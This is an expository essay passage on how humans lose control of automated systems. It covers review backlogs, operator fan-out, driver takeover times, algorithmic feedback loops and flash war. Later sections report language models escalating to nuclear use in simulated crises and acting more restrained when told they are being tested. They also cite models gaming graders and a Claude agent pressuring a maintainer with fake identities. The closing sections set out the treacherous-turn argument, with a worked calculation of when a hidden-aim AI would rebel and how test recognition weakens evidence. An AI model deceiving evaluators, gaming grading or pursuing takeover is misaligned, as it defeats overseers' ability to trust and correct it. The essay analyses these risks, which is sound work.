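Another response is to send only some of the requests to a person. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output where mistakes are very costly, proves that if demand grows at a steady percentage and review capacity stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of demand that reaches a reviewer falls towards zero. For example, if a company's agents make twice as many requests each year, a team that can just review everything today can review half of it next year and about 3% after five years. This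 keeps the queue from breaking down suddenly, but the company gradually loses control instead.

### How many machines one person can run

Roboticists have a related formula for an operator who looks after several machines. The neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops too low, and the interaction time is how long the operator needs to put it right. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time as a measure of a robot's autonomy, and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, developed the idea for teams of robots. The number of machines that one person can run, called the fan-out, is

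fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 180 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle ten drones, a number called the fan-out. Attending to the other nine takes 180 seconds, so the operator returns to the first drone just as it needs help again.

This schedule leaves the operator no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within 70% would limit the operator in the example to seven drones.

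Cummings and Mitchell also argued that the formula leaves out waiting. A drone in trouble may wait because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed the problem. They added these waits to the interaction time, so an average wait of 40 seconds would cut the fan-out in the example from ten to four. In their simulation, one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Including waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and operators losing track of the situation caused the largest share of the waiting. When the drones were automated enough that operators handled only exceptions, the reduction was still 36%.

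*Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports a more optimistic result. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, the largest manageable team was always at least as big as the fan-out, and the order in which the operator helped the robots made a large difference. The two results may be compatible. A survey robot that waits for help only loses time, so adding robots can be worthwhile even if some often stand idle, whereas an armed drone may do harm while it waits. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, report a newer model that is more accurate than those based on neglect time.

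Researchers still use the basic ratio to plan fleets. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality table for supervising drones, estimates from pilot studies that each drone needs attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these occasions are take-offs, which need five seconds. Taking manual control needs about 38 seconds, and replanning a route about 51. These figures imply a limit of roughly nine to twelve drones.

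Average workload is a poor guide to the busiest moments. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robot learning, estimates that one operator helping ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that this does not limit how many robots might call for help at once. If the robots on the most demanding task needed help independently of each other, two or more would need it at once about 4% of the time. A shared fault, such as a bad software update, could make all ten call for help together.

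### Taking over from a machine

In a handover, a task passes from machine to human, often at short notice. A driver who has been reading must notice the alert, look up, work out what is happening, choose a response, get hands and feet into position, and then steer or brake. Meanwhile, a car travelling at 120 km/h covers 100 metres every three seconds.

How well people manage a handover seems to depend on what the machine was doing for them before. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance, with an average rank correlation of +0.51 (on a scale from −1 to +1) over 16 experiments. When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, performance tended to be worse after higher degrees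 of automation, with an average correlation of −0.34 over nine experiments.

Both effects were stronger in six experiments comparing machines that gather and analyse information with machines that also select an action. The correlations there were +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues think that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation and that this awareness helps them take over. They recommend leaving people some part in decisions wherever a return to manual control matters.

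The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured manual performance after a breakdown. The method also used only the order of results, not their size, so it can show that performance got worse past this boundary but not how steeply it fell. Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system.

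In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies, with 4,556 participants, of how long drivers take to regain control from an automated car. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, so taking over in a first real emergency may well take longer than these averages suggest.

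The longest average comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers generally take longer when they have more time, so the result doesn't mean that people need 20 seconds.

The slowest drivers matter more than the mean when setting a safety limit. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes come from extreme cases, such as a driver who is asleep, and that studies left out people who never responded. Nearly all the data also came from simulators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, found that times from real cars can be quite different. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the mean time was only 1.14 seconds.

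Liang and colleagues also looked at how much warning drivers should get. Researchers suggested between 5 and 15 seconds. Drivers made their first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake after 2.65 seconds, which left six more seconds on average. They need this extra time because the first movement does not yet avoid the obstacle. If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm.

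Cutting the time limit by a few seconds can make drivers much more likely to miss it. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, young drivers in dense traffic took an average of 3.52 seconds to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 1% of the drivers would miss a limit of seven seconds, 11% a limit of five and 63% a limit of three. The real increase would probably be smaller because people hurry when they have little time, but hurried drivers also brake and steer more dangerously.

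### Does skill itself have a threshold?

The drivers in these experiments could all drive, but a person who has let a machine do a job for years may no longer be able to do it. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose that people who delegate more and more to AI keep most of their unaided skill up to a "surrender threshold" and then lose it quickly. By contrast, they consider ordinary skill decay gradual and roughly linear.

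Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the threshold. The evidence they cite shows at most that skills decline. In one study at several medical centres, doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI after some months of using it routinely. Margondai and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive but not conclusive, and note that some of it is correlational. They say that a strictly linear decline over the whole range of delegation would refute their theory.

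One proposed study would follow people who use AI and similar people who do not, and have both groups work unaided from time to time. The analysis would have to look at each person separately, because an average could hide sudden drops in skill. For example, if ten doctors each detect 90% of growths, and each month a different doctor's detection rate drops to 30%, the group's average falls by six percentage points a month until it reaches 30%, although no individual declined gradually.

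A sudden rise in failures during emergencies would not be enough to confirm the theory, because a steady loss of skill can also cause one. The pilot in the first example lost half a second a year, with no threshold in the skill itself, and still went from stopping every wrong strike to stopping none. Researchers would also have to measure how long people take and how well they do without a time limit. The tests could themselves distort the result, because working unaided regularly gives people practice.

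Margondai and colleagues accept that people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but argue that an emergency doesn't allow time for relearning. A pilot who could recover the skill in ten hours of practice has still lost control if the countdown lasts ten seconds. This part of the argument holds whether skill fades smoothly or collapses.

### How firm the limits are and what softens them

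The limits in this section rest on very different kinds of evidence, and each has its own remedies.

| Limit | Evidence | What moves or softens it |
|---|---|---|
| Response time must be shorter than time until harm | Follows from the definition; Knight Capital and takeover studies show it in practice | Automatic stops, earlier warnings, slower machines |
| Requests must not exceed review capacity | Mathematical proof; the exact delays depend on the model | Triage, more reviewers, slower agents |
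| Fan-out | Formula with simulations that partly disagree | Fewer machines, better scheduling |
| Manual performance suffers more once machines select actions | Experiments, very few on the key comparison | Leaving some choices to people |
| Unaided skill collapses past a threshold | Untested theory | Regular unaided practice |

Workload has the best-understood remedies. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper also recommends letting automated rules handle low-risk actions that are easy to reverse.

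Triage of this kind can greatly reduce delays when the reviewer is near capacity. If rules handle 40% of the 2.9 requests a minute, the average time to a decision falls from 600 seconds to 48. But the reviewer no longer sees about 560 requests in an eight-hour day, and if the rules wrongly pass one in 200 of them, nearly three bad actions a day go ahead unreviewed.

A second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the average further, to 26 seconds, and raise the tipping point from three requests a minute to six. If requests grew by 30% a year, the pair would still reach that limit in less than three years.

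Slowing the agents to 2.1 requests a minute would bring the average time down to 67 seconds with one reviewer and no triage. It would also cut the agents' output by more than a quarter, which a company under commercial pressure may refuse to accept. In some settings the operators cannot slow the pace at all, as when a ship's crew faces an incoming missile.

When a decision cannot arrive in time, the designer has to choose what happens by default. *SARC* requires the system to treat an action as denied if no operator can review it before it becomes irreversible. An overloaded reviewer then causes delays instead of unreviewed harm. This works well for a software agent trying to delete a database, which is safe while the agent waits, but badly for a car at 120 km/h. Doing nothing at that speed is also dangerous, so the car needs a way to stop safely by itself if the driver does not respond.

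## How machines reacting to each other can outrun their operators

A designer can decide what a car or a software agent does when its operator fails to respond in time, but nobody designs how two rivals' machines behave together when each responds to the other's last move. This exchange is a feedback loop, and in the simplest case one number determines whether it stabilises.

Suppose machine A responds to each action by machine B with one that is *a* times as large, and B responds to A with one that is *b* times as large. Each full round then multiplies the size of the action by *a* × *b*. The exchange dies down if this product is below one and grows if it is above one. At a product of 0.99, a disturbance of 100 shrinks to 37 after 100 rounds, while at 1.01 it grows to 270. An owner who knows only one of the two factors cannot tell whether the exchange will die down or grow.

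### Two booksellers on Amazon

In spring 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the two prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, one seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other seller's program set its own price at 1.270589 times the new figure. The product is

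0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so both prices rose by about 27% a round, or almost elevenfold in ten rounds.

The more expensive copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day the cheaper seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and the other program lowered its price to $134.97 in response. If the price rises 27% each round, it takes 51 rounds to climb from $134.97 to the peak. At one round a day, that is more than seven weeks, and an owner who checked after the first week would have found the book at about $700. At one round a second, the climb would take less than a minute.

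Each rule was reasonable by itself. The cheaper seller wanted to undercut the competition slightly. Eisen suspects that the more expensive seller had no copy and charged extra to cover buying the rival's if a customer ordered one. Against a person who kept a fixed price, either program would have settled on a sensible price. If the cheaper seller had undercut by 25% instead of 0.17%, the product of the two multipliers would have been about 0.95, and both prices would have fallen by about 5% a day.

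### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs respond to each other much faster than once a day. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, investigated together with the SEC, and their joint findings form part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. They centre on the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In New York time, the sequence was as follows:

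- By early afternoon the main share indices were already down more than 4% on the day.
- At 2:32 p.m. a large investor, which TraderPlanet names as Waddell & Reed Financial, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
- By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth about $1.9 billion.
- Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders' programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely by passing them back and forth. They ended up holding only about 200 more than before.
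- At 2:45:28 buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, according to the official timeline quoted in *The Flash Crash*. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds.
- Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.

When the fast traders' programs passed the same contracts around, trading volume rose, so the selling program sold more, which gave them more contracts to pass around. The selling program used high volume as a measure of the market's ability to absorb its sales, but almost no buyers were left.

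The indices fell a further 5–6% in minutes. The Dow was down nearly 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348, as MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reported. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier.

The five-second pause interrupted the loop and let buyers return, though it was too short for a trader to work out what was happening in the crash. No person had to decide on it. The pause covered only one exchange's futures. According to CME Group, which runs that exchange, some individual shares kept falling while the futures rallied. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in those shares, but orders moved to other venues that may not have coordinated with it. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, nearly two and a half minutes after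 the pause.

The cause of the crash remains in dispute. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) notes that American prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation in 2015, and that a senior CFTC official held him partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. Independent researchers pointed to several causes. In Scharre's reading, the analyses at least agree that automated trading made the crash worse. That is enough for the argument here, because a feedback loop can amplify a disturbance whatever started it.

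### The argument for a flash war

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that autonomous weapons could produce a similar accident, now usually called a flash war. His argument has four steps:

1. Opposing autonomous systems meet. For example, two navies that are not at war might send armed drone boats to patrol the same strait.
2. Neither side can predict what the other's system will do. Militaries keep their software secret, and they have a further reason to avoid being predictable, because an enemy who can foresee a machine's behaviour can exploit it. Testers therefore cannot try out the real encounter in advance.
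3. The systems act faster than commanders can. If one boat's software classifies a sharp turn as an attack and fires, the other boat may fire back before either headquarters knows about the turn.
4. Nobody has authority over both sides. An exchange can stop trading for everyone, but in war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'".

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which militaries program fixed "red lines" into huge drone fleets. One side's automatic response to a violation crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and the exchange escalates into global war. This could happen even if both sides published their rules, just as the booksellers' loop formed even though their rules were simple enough for a biologist to work out from a web page. Publication would help only if somebody worked out how the responses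 would combine before the fleets met.

Foreign Policy linked flash war to the "battlefield singularity", an idea from Chinese military academics. The term describes a general condition in which combat is too fast for human decisions, rather than an accident like a flash war. Armies could approach that condition over many years, one faster system at a time, without any flash war. But each increase in speed would leave less time to stop a flash war, so a gradual loss of control could make an abrupt loss more likely.

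Speed also makes it harder to end a crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) models the pressure to escalate separately from the ability to de-escalate, because both can be high in the same crisis, as they were in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev had thirteen days to negotiate. Faster systems increase the pressure to escalate by leaving less time for judgment, and they can also act too quickly for diplomats to keep up.

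### Perrow's normal accidents

Scharre bases much of his case on the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts that seem unrelated can affect each other in ways nobody anticipated. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next so quickly that operators have no time to improvise.

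Designers cannot list every possible interaction because there are too many. Ten components form 45 pairs and 100 form 4,950, not counting interactions among three or more. Complexity also slows the people trying to understand a failure. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts and ground control needed 17 minutes to find the source of the strange readings, although the crew had heard the bang. The crew survived partly because the spacecraft could tolerate the delay.

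Backup systems help less than they appear to if one event can disable them all. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut the grid power, and the tsunami it caused then swamped 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. Weapons that run the same software have the same weakness, since they all share its flaws. In war, an opponent also looks for such flaws, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely.

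Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is little help in estimating how often they will happen. If each encounter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong, a military has a 63% chance of at least one accident in 100,000 encounters. If the chance per encounter is 1 in 10 million, that falls to 1%. Scharre acknowledges that nuclear power and space travel became safer as engineers learned from accidents. Militaries may get fewer opportunities to learn, because rivals' systems rarely meet in peacetime and an early accident could start a war.

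### Language models in simulated crises

Whether an exchange escalates depends on how strongly each side responds. Researchers have tried to measure this by having language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), an early study, tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4. Each simulation had eight countries, all played by the same model. Each day for 14 days, the model chose each country's actions from a list of 27. All five models escalated, tended towards arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

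Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated a simplified version of the experiment with one small model and found that its users could easily change the result. Making the model's output less random cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear strikes. Even so, the average on the last day was 6.5, so the countries still tended to escalate over the two weeks. The study did not measure whether the more restrained countries achieved their aims, which a commander would want to know before adopting the prompt.

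In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

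GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Without a deadline, its escalation typically peaked at 175 on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, and it lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, the typical peak was 900, and it won 75% of its games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

The game also produced accidents, which replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew the action was unintended. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. This resembles the situation in the flash war argument, where a fault looks like an attack to the other side.

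League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar behaviour in a game about a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, but the models avoided war in the first two versions. The models used nuclear weapons only in the third version, which gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives may drive escalation more than the models' dispositions do. They ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered.

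*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a much larger study by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, found little nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Each model chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents the work, stresses that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

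These results conflict less than they seem. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision, while Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 8% chance of a nuclear threat or worse, 93% of games would include one, close to Payne's 100% for nuclear signalling. A 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would put it in about 47% of games, compared with Payne's 95%. Repetition could therefore explain much of the gap between the studies, but the rest would need another explanation, such as goals, deadlines or feedback between the players. Payne's 95% may also be somewhat too high, because it seems to count every choice above tactical use on the scale, including strategic threats that involve no strike.

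The models were also inconsistent. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five identical runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Even an opponent with a copy of such a system could hardly predict what it would do, which supports the second step of the flash war argument.

A model that suspects it is being tested may look more restrained in a simulation than it would be in use. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war under various conditions, collecting 12,800 judgments. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100, with a drop in every model.

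The simulation can also add to the escalation. In the 2024 design, a language model summarised the consequences of each day's actions, and the players responded to that summary. If the model described a skirmish too dramatically, the next day's responses could be harsher. *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) lists "escalation-through-adjudication" among the reasons not to let such games inform policy without an auditable safety case.

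In all of these experiments, the simulated leaders take turns and the program waits for each answer, so none of them tests whether machines outrun people. The results are evidence about whether an exchange between language models would escalate, but its speed would depend on the weapons and the rules for using them.

### How weapons differ from trading programs

A trading program can keep sending orders almost indefinitely, but a launcher eventually runs out of missiles. Scharre treats an empty magazine as the final limit on what a runaway weapon can do. If an exchange started with one missile and grew by 27% a round, as the book prices did, it would use up 100 missiles in 14 rounds and then stop, even if the software was programmed to continue.

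Travel time also slows an exchange of missiles or drones. If each missile takes ten minutes to arrive and each side responds only to impacts, those 14 rounds last two hours and 20 minutes, which gives commanders time to talk. If the machines are so close that a round takes ten seconds, the exchange is over in 140 seconds. Distance slows the exchange less when software responds to a detected launch instead of an impact.

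Governments can deliberately keep their autonomous weapons away from a rival's, whereas trading programs have to meet in the same market. Governments can also forbid a weapon to answer an attack with a larger one, which limits how much their side escalates in each exchange. A sudden exchange between drones may not change much in a war that is already intense, but it is more dangerous in a crisis between countries that are not yet fighting.

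The comparison with markets is too optimistic in one respect, because nobody can reverse a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades of 6 May. A flash war could therefore do permanent harm even if it were brief and used few weapons.

Nobody has recorded a flash war. This is only weak evidence against the danger, because few autonomous weapons from opposing sides have met without people in control. A statistical rule of thumb is that if an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. A hundred encounters without a flash war would therefore be compatible with a rate as high as 3% per encounter, and nobody has published a count of encounters so far.

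Few physical limits slow cyber operations. An attacker can reuse software, copy it for almost nothing and reach distant targets with little delay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI could make cyber conflict cheaper, more widespread and perhaps harder to detect. A victim who doesn't know who attacked may also retaliate against the wrong country. Other limits remain. An attack may work only against systems with a particular flaw, and defenders can repair the flaw or disconnect their machines once they notice the attack.

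Missile defence leaves little time for people to intervene, so militaries already let some systems fire without approval for each shot. But the supply of interceptors is limited, and they are normally aimed at incoming weapons, so firing one does not by itself provoke a larger response. That changes if a government connects the same sensors to a system that strikes back. A false alarm could then launch an attack, and the other side's sensors would detect real missiles.

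## Gradual and sudden loss of control across a whole society

A flash war would start between a few machines and might end within minutes. Some researchers fear a much larger loss of control, in which humanity as a whole can no longer decide what happens to it. Some of them think people's influence will shrink over years through a series of sensible decisions, while others think AI systems will take power suddenly after behaving well for a long time.

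### Institutions that no longer need people

Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well most of the time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this is partly because people steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot run without people's work and consent. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than votes and boycotts, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

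In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms serve consumers because they have money to spend, and most consumers have money because employers need their work. If AI systems do that work more cheaply, these people lose their wages, and firms have less reason to serve them.

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator's soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Cultures also depend on people. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one no matter how few followers remained.

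Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and 10% from taxes on AI companies. A strike by half the workforce costs it 45% of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If AI takes over most of the work and the two shares swap, the same strike costs 5%, and the government can wait it out. Citizens keep the right to strike and vote, so their nominal control is unchanged.

The best evidence for this argument comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly off oil or similar income. These governments tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they need less from them. Norway is an exception, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore outlast the state's dependence on its citizens, which helped produce them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its schools, police and army,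 so it doesn't fully test what happens when a state needs almost no one.

Competitive pressure of the kind described earlier is enough to cause this loss of control, even if no machine is hostile and nobody wants it. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

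One institution may not be able to correct the effects of another. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. That would replace the lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state would now depend on it for income, which would give the state more power over them. The companies could also spend some of their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

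People could stay well off for a long time while their share of economic and political decisions shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. In the paper's simple model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that people were keeping their influence, and a process that looks gradual over a century could be abrupt for the workers in it.

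### Authority that nobody can take back

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how such a decline could become permanent. Companies need ever more AI to keep up with operations that AI already runs. Infrastructure and markets come to depend on AI so heavily that removing it would cause a collapse, and people lose the skills to take over. Governments also hand their defences to AI, because an army without it would lose. Each of these decisions saves time or money, and none of them gives power away on its own.

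Suppose a city lets an AI system dispatch its ambulances. In the first year, the former dispatchers can take over within an hour, so switching the system off does little harm. Ten years later, the dispatchers have left, the hospitals have arranged their shifts around the system, and people would die if it were off for a day. The mayor may still have the authority, information, time and skill to switch it off, but will hardly ever choose to. Effective control therefore depends on how much harm using it would cause, as well as on authority, information, time and skill.

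People can depend on a system without losing control of it, though. The danger is greatest when they can neither do without the system nor change it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI infrastructure to the power grid, which also can't be switched off without serious disruption. Yet engineers repair the grid, regulators set its rules, and companies replace its power stations one at a time. Similarly, a city could depend on AI dispatch fairly safely if it could correct the system's mistakes and change suppliers.

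### Why good behaviour may be weak evidence

The main argument that humans could lose control suddenly is about an AI system that has aims of its own and hides them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called the moment such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

The argument rests on two broader claims by Bostrom, summarised in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, good or bad. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for many of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's standard example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would prevent people from switching it off, because once off it could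 make no more.

The argument from concealed aims has four steps:

1. Training may leave an AI system with aims that its developers did not intend.
2. If the system pursues those aims openly while it is weak, people will retrain it or shut it down.
3. A system that can plan ahead can foresee this, so it has reason to behave well while it is weak.
4. Once it could succeed in resisting people, that reason disappears.

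The change could be abrupt, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system values a successful takeover at 100, continuing to run as before at 10, and a shutdown after a failed attempt at 0. An attempt with probability p of success is worth 100p, which is more than 10 when p is above 10%. The system would therefore switch from behaving perfectly to rebelling if p rose from 9% to 11%.

The same calculation suggests that some systems would reveal their intentions. AI companies replace their models often, and a system that expected to be replaced next month might value continuing to run at only 1. It would then make an attempt if its chance of success were above 1%. Most attempts at such low odds would fail, which would give people a warning.

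Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence that a system has no hidden aims if the system can recognise tests. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that their system has hidden aims, and it then passes 500 tests. Assume that a system without hidden aims would pass them all, and that one with hidden aims misbehaves only in tests it fails to recognise. If a system with hidden aims fails to recognise one test in 100, it has a 0.7% chance of passing all 500, so the developers can lower their estimate to below 0.1%. If it fails to recognise only one in 10,000, it has about a 95% chance of passing them all, and the estimate falls only to 9.6%.

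In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI system really could succeed in going rogue "dangerous inputs". Developers can ensure that a system follows instructions on safe inputs, where it could not succeed, but they also need it to behave well on dangerous ones, where a failed test could be catastrophic. Handing authority to AI turns safe inputs into dangerous ones. For example, an agent that drafts emails for a power company cannot black out a city, but it might be able to if the company let it run the control room. The gradual process that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would therefore give a system with hidden aims more opportunities to go rogue.

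Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also expect speed to make things worse. They think AI will probably pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, will very likely pursue the wrong goals, and will then most likely cause human extinction. They point out that in the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Go has fixed rules, and a program can play against itself millions of times, so the comparison probably overstates how fast AI would improve at tasks that require learning from the outside world.

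### Paul Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training AI models on people's ratings, gave three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run the world as people do now, and that even a president who tried to stop them would fail. He put the risk over those three years at roughly 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

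A week later, in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk over the next year at about 10%. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to 27% over three years, while his earlier estimate of a coin flip over three years requires about 21% a year. The two estimates are compatible because the coin flip assumes full speed, and for full speed he put the one-year risk at "significantly more than" 10%.

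He gave several reasons:

- **Speed.** Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if development does not slow. His main short-term worry was that AI increasingly automates AI research, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. He also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.
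- **Training.** Developers reward models for high scores, and the models learn to game the grading instead of helping people, as Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports.
- **Tests.** Models can notice a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. This fits the simulated war decisions described earlier, in which one sentence about a test made every model less willing to fight.
- **Brakes.** In Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he warns that "our brakes are not good enough". A company that paused for safety might find that a rival had already stolen its models or methods. Intruders with very little skill had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, he said in remarks quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.
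- **Confusion.** An AI system that resisted a shutdown could recruit human allies and make it hard for the public to tell whether AI, the government or the companies had caused the crisis.

Christiano's percentages are expert judgements that are not based on a model or a record of past cases. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. He called on AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, and acknowledged that few people share this view.

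The evidence about speed and security is strong, but the link from gaming a score to taking over the world is weaker. A model that cheats on a coding test has no obvious reason to seek power over society. Instrumental convergence is a possible reason, since a system that controlled its graders could be sure of a high score, but this applies only if the system plans far beyond its immediate task.

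Christiano's main example was a British government test in which a Claude agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project. This supports his claim that models can pursue a task at other people's expense. But the testers found out, which is some evidence that current systems still misbehave where people can see them. The argument from concealed aims is most worrying when applied to systems that no longer misbehave visibly.

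### Slow damage and sudden collapse

The debate between these two camps leaves out a third possibility, that a gradual cause leads to a sudden collapse. Kasirzadeh calls the risk of an abrupt catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system "decisive." She contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

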